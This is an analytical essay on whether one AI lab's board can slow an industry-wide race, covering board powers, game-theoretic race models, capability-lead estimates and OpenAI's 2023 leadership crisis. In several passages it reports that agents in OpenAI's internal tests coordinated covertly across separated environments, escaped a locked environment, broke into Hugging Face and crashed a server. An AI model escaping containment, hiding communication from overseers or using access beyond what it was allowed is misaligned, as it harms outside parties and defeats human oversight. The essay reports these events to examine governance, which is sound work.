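# Limits of single-firm boards in slowing an industry-wide AI race

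## What a lab's board can decide and where its power ends

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable AI models. The best known, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, each answer to a board of directors (in Google DeepMind's case, that of its parent company, Alphabet). OpenAI and Anthropic gave their boards unusual freedom to put safety ahead of profit, and some people have hoped that such directors could slow the technology's development. The main objection is that each board governs only one of several competing companies, so a lab whose directors hold it back may just fall behind while the race continues at the same speed.

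### Powers on paper and in use

A lab's directors appoint the chief executive and can dismiss him, as OpenAI's board did in November 2023 with Sam Altman, who returned within days. They approve large spending, which is an important power when data centers cost billions of dollars. They also approve the company's main policies, including its safety framework, a published document that sets out which model capabilities call for which safeguards. They can delay a release, but they do not build or test models themselves.

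A nonprofit controls OpenAI, which has been a public benefit corporation since October 2025. This is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, only the nonprofit's board can appoint the corporation's directors, and it can also remove them. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, including halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the corporation's board but may attend all its meetings.

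For some time, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the committee had ever used its power to delay a model. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell Fortune (2025), citing the confidentiality of the committee's proceedings. He later testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more data had delayed a model on many other occasions. He recalled no pushback. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), which quotes the testimony, calls this encouraging, though it regards OpenAI's restructuring as a major loss for the public. OpenAI has not disclosed when or why the delays happened, so they show little more than that the power works.

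A veto on releases also comes too late to prevent harm during internal testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in its internal tests had escaped a locked environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. This damage did not depend on any decision to release a model. The committee's written remit covers developing models as well as deploying them, but OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security" in that remit. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the committee could stop a training run on its own authority.

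### What a public-interest director would need to know

A public-interest director is a board member whose appointer, or the law, expects them to serve the public and not only shareholders. The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit are examples. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. Investors have reason to be wary of such directors. According to a paper on these "mission guardians" described by Governance Intelligence, investors who keep a way to override the directors run less risk of severe losses, but the directors may then be worse at pursuing safety.

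To decide well whether to delay a new model, a director has to know what it can do, how hard the testers tried to find out, and what has gone wrong inside the company lately. Nearly all of this information comes from people who work for the chief executive. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, described how it reached the board at OpenAI. A Preparedness Team studied dangerous capabilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which chose what to send on to the leadership and the board. The chief executive appointed the advisory group after consulting the board, and its members had no protection against removal. The board depended on the chief executive's appointees for the information it would need to overrule him. Caputo proposed having the board ratify the appointments, protecting the members' jobs and setting aside money for their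 work.

Kolter's right to see the safety information that the corporation's board sees does not solve this, because management still largely decides what reaches that board. According to Not For Private Gain, a team at OpenAI noticed as early as May, weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, that agents in supposedly separate test environments were writing to each other on an improvised message board, but the team did not grasp what this meant. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee. The committee's members serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff.

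Even if management were completely candid, a director would struggle to judge the lab's risks and its position against rivals. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 until November 2023, told the US Senate in *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024) that no agreed method existed for comparing the capabilities of AI systems or assessing their risks. Internal reports also give directors little information about rivals. What a lab loses by delaying depends on its lead, which is the time the second-placed lab would need to reach the first-placed lab's present capability, and that lead depends on models other companies have not released.

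A lab's board may need an outside perspective more than expertise. After Altman's dismissal, Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita argued that AI companies should look for "cognitive distance", the gap between how developers and outsiders see the risks. According to Board Agenda's summary, he thought the directors who dismissed Altman may have had too little of it because many were AI experts, and that the business people who replaced them may also have had too little.

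### The argument in steps

Suppose, though, that the directors are independent, well informed and willing to act. The case against relying on them then goes like this:

1. A board commands only its own company.
2. The danger depends on what all the frontier labs do, because a catastrophe that starts at any one of them can reach everybody.
3. When one lab holds back, its rivals remain free to go on, and they may gain customers, staff and investment.
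4. One board therefore cannot slow the industry. It may only change who leads it.

The underlying problem is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. In the example below, two labs can each slow down or race. The scores are invented, and only their order matters.

| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
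|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| **Lab A races** | A 4, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

Suppose two labs, A and B, must each choose whether to race or slow down. If B slows, A scores 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A scores 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B, so both race and score 1 when they could each have scored 3 by slowing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) applied this idea to the AI labs after more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to pace development, which means deliberately slowing the improvement of frontier models without stopping it. The signatories held that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

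With more than two labs, the same situation is called a collective action problem: everyone gains if all contribute, but no one gains by contributing alone. Suppose a lab loses *c* by slowing down, and its slowdown reduces the danger by an amount worth *b* to each of *n* labs. A lab that slows down alone gets *b* − *c*. If all of them slow down, each gets *nb* − *c*. When *b* is smaller than *c* but *nb* is larger, every lab would like all of them to slow down, but none wants to go first. With five labs, *b* = 1 and *c* = 3, a lab that slows down alone loses 2, while each gains 2 if all five slow down.

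This explains the behavior of a self-interested lab well, but it is a weaker reason for a public-interest director to give up, because her job is to count the benefit to everyone. In the example, a lone slowdown produces 5 units of safety across the industry at a cost of 3, so she should vote for it. She could rightly refuse for a separate reason, that rivals would fill the gap and *b* would shrink to almost nothing. A board that withholds a model removes only the model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what other labs would create anyway. If a competitor ships an equivalent model a month later, the board has gained a month. If the competitor is also more careless and takes the lead, the board may have made things worse. The argument against slowing down alone therefore depends less on the dilemma than on how rivals respond, which can differ from case to case.

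China is often cited as the rival that no American agreement would bind. In 2024 Toner told the Senate that Chinese developers were far from poised to overtake the United States. That assessment is now dated, since by July 2026 Axios was reporting that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were closing the gap.

### Who holds the view

Tallarita (2023) argues in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* that even the most creative corporate governance "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks". Matteo Gatti, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, explains the reasoning. A lab that binds itself tightly can lose its people and their knowledge to a rival without such constraints, and Microsoft was preparing to arrange such a move when it offered to hire Altman. A charter that truly ruled out the pursuit of profit would also leave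 the lab short of capital, since investors would favor rivals that were vaguer about profit.

Tallarita also saw a limit on boards that is unrelated to competition. Corporate governance deals with unforeseen events by giving someone final authority over a company's assets, but that authority is of little use if the asset is an AI system that nobody can switch off. He wanted legal controls like those governments apply to nuclear proliferation, though he thought boards had a useful role in the transition.

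Toner and Tasha McCauley, another of the directors who dismissed Altman, reached a similar conclusion from experience. In *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board* (2024), they wrote that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and called on governments to build effective regulation. Their evidence comes from one company, where the board lost, and not from a case where a board held its lab back while others sped ahead. Toner discussed competition more in her Senate testimony four months later. She said that companies were under enormous pressure to beat one another to market, and that in some of them the launch date determined how much safety work could be done beforehand.

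Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, addressed this theme for the Brookings Institution in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026), published in September. A month later, in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), he objected that a White House accord with the companies let them define the scope and scale of their own oversight. His objection concerns who sets the standard, and it would apply even if the labs were not racing.

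### Amoral drift

A board can also fail because pressure for profit leads it to abandon its commitments. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments over time. In their account, a bidder offers shareholders a good price for a company that it plans to run in a dirtier and more profitable way. Each small shareholder knows that one vote will not decide the outcome, feels no responsibility for it, and sells. Directors who want to keep control anticipate such a bid and adopt the dirty strategy themselves.

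The Harvard Law Review's chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) applies the idea of amoral drift to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had limited their shareholders' power to avoid it. The pressure comes from what the chapter calls "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers with a large stake in the company's future profits, rather than from shareholders. At OpenAI, Microsoft and the staff got Altman reinstated.

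Amoral drift occurs when directors no longer want to restrain the lab or find that they can't. The single-firm argument is that even if they do restrain it, the rest of the industry will carry on. A lab might resist drift by changing who holds equity and on what terms, but changing its own charter won't bind a competitor. The two problems reinforce each other, since OpenAI's employees could threaten to quit only because another company was ready to hire them.

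### What a single board can still do

Some dangers come from a single lab, and rivals' behavior hardly affects them. On June 27, 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping it was not required. The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and three days later the company resumed its cyber evaluations. If the board had known of this and insisted on a halt, it might well have spared Hugging Face, whatever Anthropic or Google were doing. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a broader version of this argument when he joined OpenAI's nonprofit board and its safety committee. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, judged that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, but he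 joined because he believed OpenAI could still reduce it significantly.

A lab's restraint can also set an example. By 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had voluntary safety frameworks that tied safeguards to capabilities, though their similarity alone does not show whether one lab influenced the others. Directors who understand a lab's tests can also tell regulators things that no outsider could. Under OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General, members of one of its nonprofit's board committees must be available to meet his office twice a year.

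Boards would matter if rules came to bind every lab, because somebody inside each company would have to order compliance and check on it. In an essay that Lawfare quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects a mixture of voluntary steps and government actions "that bind everyone". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that coordinates risk management among most of the major labs, could do part of this work, but another Lawfare article notes that it lacks statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. Defending boards on these grounds means accepting most of the argument that their power is limited, since they would be carrying out an industry-wide slowdown that somebody else had to bring about.

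Three questions determine which side a real episode supports. Did the board hold back, or did executives or an engineering problem cause the delay? Did rivals gain customers, staff or money, or move closer to the frontier, in ways they would not have otherwise? Did other labs adopt the same restraint, either by copying it or because a government required it? Amoral drift predicts that the board never holds back, while the single-firm argument predicts that it does but that rivals profit and do not follow.

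## What race models say about one lab slowing down

In most mathematical models of AI races, one lab slowing down makes the world safer, though by much less than if every lab slowed down. How much less depends on how its rivals respond. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) is more pessimistic, saying that a company that pauses while its rivals continue could lose years of work "while the world is no safer".

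### Trading safety for speed

The best-known model is more than a decade old. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, each free to gain speed by skipping precautions. The model has five quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely.
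- *µ* shows how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When *µ* is 1, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is the enmity between teams. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*.

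The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own.

Suppose two teams have *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, so each considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Neither knows its own capability or its rival's. Both have chosen the same safety level *s*, and one considers lowering its level by a small amount ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε, and a win is worth *s*, so it gains ε*s*. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of races it would have won anyway, so it loses ε/2. The gain exceeds the loss whenever *s* is above 1/2, so both teams lower their safety to 1/2, and the race ends in disaster half the time. If both had kept to full safety, each would have had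 a 50% chance of a safe victory instead of 25%.

In general, teams that know nothing about capabilities choose *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or full safety if that number is above 1. The paper also gives formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *µ* = 1 they produce these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 |
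|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% |

More teams increase the danger here because each one wins less often and so has less to lose by taking an extra risk. Lower enmity reduces the danger because teams mind losing to a rival less. Knowledge increases it because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. However, extra teams reduce the danger if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams gamble and more competitors make a weak team less likely to win.

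When every team's capability is public, the leading team's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*. With *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead sets its safety level at only 0.3, since anything higher would tempt the second team to cut its precautions and compete.

Armstrong and colleagues' set-up also makes it possible to calculate what happens when one team commits to full safety whatever the others do, a case they did not examine. The two ignorant teams start with a 50% chance of disaster. If team A moves to *s* = 1 and team B stays at 0.5, A wins only one race in eight, and the chance of disaster falls slightly, to 44%. But B does better by taking more precautions against such a slow rival, and its best choice is about 0.82. B then wins two races in three, and the chance of disaster drops to 12%. Even A does better than before, because all its victories are now safe.

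This benefit holds only if B knows about A's commitment and believes it. It also shrinks quickly as more teams join. With three teams, the same commitment by one of them lowers the chance of disaster only from 67% to about 50%, because the other two are still racing each other.

### When rivals would slow down too

In that model the rival becomes more careful out of self-interest, without any agreement. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, asked when labs would cooperate deliberately. By cooperation they meant that each lab keeps its spending on safety at an acceptable level, expecting the others to do the same, while the labs still compete in other ways.

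Let *p* be the chance that the rival cooperates. A lab that cooperates gets *a* if the rival does the same and *b* if it doesn't. A lab that defects gets *c* against a cooperating rival and *d* against another defector. Cooperation makes sense when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Each of the five conditions that Askell and colleagues list changes one variable in this inequality. Cooperation becomes more likely when labs trust each other (a higher *p*), when they gain a lot from mutual cooperation (a higher *a*), when a lab that cooperates alone loses little (a higher *b*), when labs gain little by cheating a cooperative rival (a lower *c*), and when a general race would hurt everyone (a lower *d*).

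The two-lab example earlier, in which slowing meant cooperating, had *a* = 3, *b* = 0, *c* = 4 and *d* = 1. The left side is then 3*p* and the right side 3*p* + 1, so no amount of trust is enough. If fines or lawsuits cut *c*, the reward for racing past a cautious rival, from 4 to 2, cooperation becomes the better choice when *p* is above one half. A board can raise *p* by letting rivals see what its lab is doing, but it has little influence over *c*, which depends mostly on courts, regulators and customers. The paper uses the same reasoning to explain why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, don't usually race to the bottom on safety.

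Cooperation is harder when labs are competing closely, because a small betrayal can change who leads, and easier when they deal with each other repeatedly, because they can reward and punish each other. Askell and colleagues also doubted that the race has a finish line, and they pointed out that being first is not always an advantage, since latecomers can copy the leader's research. When that happens, a board would give up little by having its lab wait.

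*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race with no finish line. At every moment, each of two firms chooses a speed from 0 to 1. A safety threshold, which could stand for progress in alignment research, rises at a fixed speed *g*. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster may end both firms' profits for good. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's.

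The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. If the hazard, suitably averaged, is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), lasting restraint is impossible because either firm would do better by racing. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, the firms cannot both keep racing at full speed indefinitely, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while. Between the two values, either racing or restraint can persist, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

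In this middle range, a leader that slows down loses its lead in any case, because the follower keeps going until it catches up. The outcome then depends on whether the follower slows down too. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a leader that slows down while its rival never does earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing from the start. If the rival does slow down, both firms stay at the safety threshold permanently and face no risk. The firms in the model care only about profit, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if they also counted some of society's losses. Counting those losses is a public-interest director's job, so in this range she could change what her lab does.

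Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. A firm that can hide a new model before deploying it can build up a lead before its rival notices. In the middle range, pacing may survive only if the time a firm can keep a model hidden is short enough. This differs from the earlier finding that information is dangerous because Armstrong's teams choose once and cannot react to one another. Labs watch each other for years, so the later model is probably the better guide on this point.

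*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment with human players. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and players also responded to what their opponent had just done. A game with volunteers is a weak guide to how companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars behave, but it suggests that a lab might find it hard to remain careful after losing the lead because of a pause.

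### A six-month pause, worked through

None of these models gives a board an answer in months, so the following simple calculation uses made-up numbers. A leading lab's rivals would need four months at their normal speed to reach its current level, and the lab stops improving its AI systems for six months.

| Rivals' speed during the pause | Months of normal progress they make | Delay to the frontier | Leader's position afterward |
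|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 6 | 4 months | 2 months behind |
| Two-thirds speed | 4 | 6 months | Level |
| Half speed | 3 | 6 months | 1 month ahead |

If a lab with a four-month lead pauses for six months while its rivals continue at full speed, the frontier stands still for four months, until the rivals reach the leader's level. They then advance it at the usual rate, so the pause delays the frontier by four months and leaves the lab that paused two months behind. If the rivals depend on the leader's work and fall to half speed without it, they don't catch up during the pause. The frontier is then delayed by the full six months, and the leader is still one month ahead.

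Even in the bad case, the pause delays the frontier by the length of the lab's four-month lead. The last two months add no delay and only put the lab further behind. A board that knew its lead exactly could end the pause after four months, when the labs would be level. If the second-placed lab paused instead, that would not delay the frontier at all, although in Armstrong's model a leader that was further ahead would take more precautions.

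The calculation leaves out the customers, staff and investors that the lab might lose during a pause. It also assumes that the lab restarts at its old speed, though a lab whose data centers kept growing in the meantime could restart faster.

### How far ahead the leaders are

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a capabilities index. On that index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The two averages cover different periods, so they don't show that Chinese models are further behind than open-weight ones.

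The gap also depends on what the tests measure. An October 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune their models to tests they have seen. A director who relied on public scores could therefore think rivals are closer than they are.

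The gaps between the top American labs are harder to measure in months. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model. The commentator scaling01 (2026) reported in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that it ranked third on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A ranking doesn't show how far apart the models are, but the open-weight figures set a rough limit. The second-placed lab's best model is at least as good as the best open-weight model, so on Epoch AI's index the top lab's lead over the second has averaged four months at most, and probably less. None of these figures covers unreleased models.

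### Whether followers depend on leaders

A follower can learn from a leader by reading its research, hiring its staff or stealing its secrets. It can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. US officials accused Chinese companies of distillation in September 2026, and there is dispute about how much the technique matters.

A month earlier, AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published *How to pace the US frontier*, had estimated the American lead over China at four to eight months. It nevertheless thought China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms Americans discovered. This is the group's judgment rather than a measurement.

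The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, worked out how dependent a follower must be for such an estimate to hold. In his model the follower's speed has two parts: its own research, which moves at speed *a*, and learning from the leader, which closes a share *δ* of the remaining gap *G* each month. The second part fades as the gap narrows. If the leader halts, the follower catches up after

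ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)/*δ* months.

For a six-month lead to last 12 months, the leader must initially account for about 80% of the follower's progress. The share is 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead. Gan took the 12-month figure from AI Futures Project, so his percentages follow from that estimate and are not separate evidence for it.

If the lead is four months and the catch-up time is one year, the formula puts the leader a little over three weeks ahead after a six-month pause, which is close to the half-speed row in the table. Slowing down instead of stopping is even safer for the leader. The lead may shrink, but it never disappears as long as the leader moves at least as fast as the follower could using only its own research.

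These estimates are for a halt by the whole United States, but a board can halt only one lab. If Anthropic stopped, Chinese companies could keep learning from OpenAI and Google, which would continue their own research. The full-speed row is therefore more realistic for a single American lab, unless its rivals rely on that lab's work in particular.

Boards can use this dependence to slow imitators by delaying releases. Distillation needs access to a model's outputs, so a delay deprives imitators of material even if the lab's own research continues. Delaying a release does not prevent theft, however. AI Futures Project considers American labs far from secure against foreign governments. If so, a rival may steal the best work of a lab that races ahead soon after the lab finishes it. Slowing down while improving security could even leave the United States with a larger lead.

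### When one lab's restraint is futile

One lab's restraint is closest to futile when its lead is short, its rivals are numerous and don't depend on it, and little of the danger arises inside the lab. The number of rivals and the source of the danger get less attention than the lead, but they can matter just as much.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which three labs decide how much of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. When all three labs race in the model, each spends half its computing power on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

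If one lab cuts that research almost to nothing, its rivals also cut back, but only from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. A common rule binding all three labs to the same cut would lower that chance to 6%. The lab acting alone therefore achieves 27% of the reduction in risk that the rule would.

The race speeds up as the number of labs grows. Each lab spends 11% of its computing power on capability research when there are two labs, 50% when there are three and 95% when there are four. If one lab slows down a little, a rival's chance of winning rises. The rival then has more to lose from a catastrophe, which is a reason for caution, but it may also gain more from extra speed. In Gan's model rivals become more cautious only if the prize is more than *n*(*n* − 2) times the value that each lab keeps anyway, where *n* is the number of labs. This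 always holds with two labs, but the prize must be more than three times that value with three labs, eight times with four and 15 times with five. With many labs, a small slowdown by one may therefore make its rivals go faster.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reached a similar conclusion in a different way. In their model, splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they all race to build artificial general intelligence even though each can expect to be worse off if it succeeds.

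In Gan's three-lab example, most of the improvement comes from the reduced danger inside the lab that slows down. By his formula, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 61% even if the two rivals did not react, because one of three sources of danger would have almost disappeared. Their reaction lowers it by only four more points. In Armstrong's model, by contrast, only the winner can cause a disaster, so a team that drops back passes much of the danger on to whoever wins. A board deciding whether to pause has to judge which model better fits the risk it faces. Gan's is closer for accidents during testing, such as the Hugging Face break-in, and Armstrong's for the misuse of a capability that several labs are about to release, where any one lab may add little risk.

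Gan's percentages come from a scenario and are not forecasts. He took the 75% from AI Futures Project, while the surveys of AI researchers he cites give medians of 5% to 10%. He also assumed that each lab keeps a constant pace and spends a fixed share on safety. If the danger at full speed is below about 12%, his model cannot reproduce the race it starts from. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms likewise cannot sustain pacing at all when the hazard is low. Rivals are therefore least likely to follow a lab's example when they think the danger is small, even if they are wrong.

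## OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, November 2023

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman on a Friday in November 2023. By the following Wednesday he was back in charge, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board. Models of the AI race don't account for such a reversal, because they treat each lab as a single decision-maker that can carry out whatever it decides. The directors never said they wanted to slow OpenAI's work, although people often cite the episode as proof that a board cannot stop a frontier lab's work.

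### A charity in charge

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. When it needed more money for research, it created for-profit subsidiaries that could sell equity to investors and grant it to staff. The nonprofit's board oversaw all of them under an arrangement that OpenAI revised in 2025.

Shareholders of an ordinary company can vote out its directors or sue them, but a nonprofit has no shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains that OpenAI's directors owed their duties to the nonprofit's charitable purposes, so they had no obligation to maximize investors' returns. Typically only a fellow director or the state attorney general could sue them for neglecting those purposes. OpenAI's website advised investors to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", and investors had agreed to cap their profits at up to 100 times what they put in.

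By November 2023 the board had shrunk to six people. Three worked for OpenAI: Altman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board. The other three, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, were independent and held no equity in OpenAI. Sutskever had considered replacing Altman for at least a year. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, his sworn testimony from October 2025, he thought it impossible until enough directors had left that the majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Four of the six directors eventually voted to dismiss Altman, the minimum for a majority.

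The directors had also been arguing about whom to add to the board. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) reviews the depositions unsealed in *Musk v. Altman*. The board had considered several AI safety researchers, including Paul Christiano. Toner testified that Altman stalled, generally proposed people from commercial startups, and did much to deadlock the board.

### Toner's paper and Anthropic's delay

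A research paper made relations worse. Toner worked at CSET, a Georgetown University center that studies security and technology. In October 2023, CSET published *Decoding Intentions*, which she wrote with two colleagues. *Decoding Intentions* examines how governments and companies can convince others that they mean what they say about AI. It recommends costly signals, which are statements or actions that will leave the sender worse off if it goes back on its word. One type involves "installment costs", which the sender incurs in the future instead of at the start.

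One of the paper's examples was the first Claude model, which Anthropic trained in the spring of 2022 but released only in March 2023, after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Toner and her co-authors argued that by waiting until another company had a comparable product on the market, Anthropic showed that it wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have provoked. They were more critical of OpenAI, arguing that the way it launched its products drowned out its deliberate efforts to signal caution.

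The delay did not prevent a race. ChatGPT gained more than 100 million users in two months, and *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how it set off a contest among venture-backed startups and the largest technology companies. Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI within a few months. According to the CSET paper, Google created a "green lane" to speed products through its safety and ethics reviews. In China, nearly every major technology company wanted its own chatbot, according to CNAS's *China's Censors Are Afraid of What Chatbots Might Say* (2023), and Baidu planned to release one the next month.

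If releasing Claude in the summer of 2022 would have caused the same excitement as ChatGPT, Anthropic's restraint delayed that excitement by perhaps half a year. Its main rival, OpenAI, then released first, and other companies hurried to follow OpenAI instead of copying Anthropic's restraint. Anthropic lost the chance to become a household name, but the loss was not crippling, since it soon raised very large sums as well. It could follow quickly because it had delayed only the release, not its research. There is no sign that Anthropic's board had to force the delay on its executives, so this is a case of a single firm showing restraint rather than a board using its power.

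Axios (2023) called the paper "one source of tension" between Altman and the board. Toner later said that Altman began lying to other directors to push her out (Fortune, 2024). McCauley testified that Altman had falsely quoted her as saying that Toner should obviously leave. Sutskever, who would soon vote with Toner, thought that publishing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported removing her. Most directors of an ordinary company would probably agree with him. Toner's position was easier to defend at OpenAI because its directors owed their loyalty to a mission that a rival's caution might also serve.

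### Five days

On Friday, November 17, the board announced Altman's departure. It said that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its work, but it gave no example (OpenAI, 2023). Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The directors removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay as president. He resigned the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report that three others had also left, including the director of research.

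By Saturday, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had lawyers drawing up papers for a new company for people leaving OpenAI, according to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. Nadella testified that he did not want them to start their own firm or be recruited elsewhere.

That weekend the directors also talked to Anthropic about a merger, though accounts of the talks differ. The Decoder's *OpenAI board spoke with Anthropic about possible merger* relayed a report at the time that the board wanted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to run OpenAI and that he declined. Sutskever remembered a call in which Anthropic's leaders were excited but raised practical obstacles, and he said that the other directors were much more supportive than he was, Toner most of all. In a post quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s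 Bombshell Deposition*, Toner denied both that she had arranged the call and that the others supported a merger. At the trial she called it "an option worth considering", according to Field and Lopatto's (2026) *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Everyone agrees that the two labs discussed a merger and that none followed. It was the only idea that week that might have directly changed the race, by removing a competitor, though OpenAI's staff could still have gone to Microsoft.

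On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming service Twitch. On Monday Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research lab there. The same day nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees, by Fan and Nguyen's count, signed a letter threatening to follow them to Microsoft unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. The letter said Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, although Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier.

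Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced a deal, and Altman and Brockman returned on Wednesday. D'Angelo was the only director to keep his seat. Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined the board. Nadella acknowledged at the trial that he had vetoed some proposed directors and approved others, although Taylor said that the outgoing board had formally appointed the new members. Nadella told the court that he had mostly suggested general business leaders because he "didn't think the challenge was safety." Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

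### What the directors wanted

After Altman returned, the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's summary, they found that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reported that the new directors repeated this in May 2024, when Toner and McCauley argued publicly for regulation.

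The review warrants some suspicion because the side that prevailed commissioned it, and McCauley testified that she had doubted whether Taylor could be impartial about Altman. But the directors who lost give the same account on the main point. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026). McCauley said that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

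Safety was still part of the dispute. In her deposition McCauley agreed that six incidents had contributed to the decision:

- Altman's delay in adding a safety expert to the board
- his claim that OpenAI's internal safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, then its leading model
- his failure to disclose a test of GPT-4 in India that had skipped the safety board's review
- his failure to tell the directors about ChatGPT before its release
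- his false account of what McCauley had said about Toner
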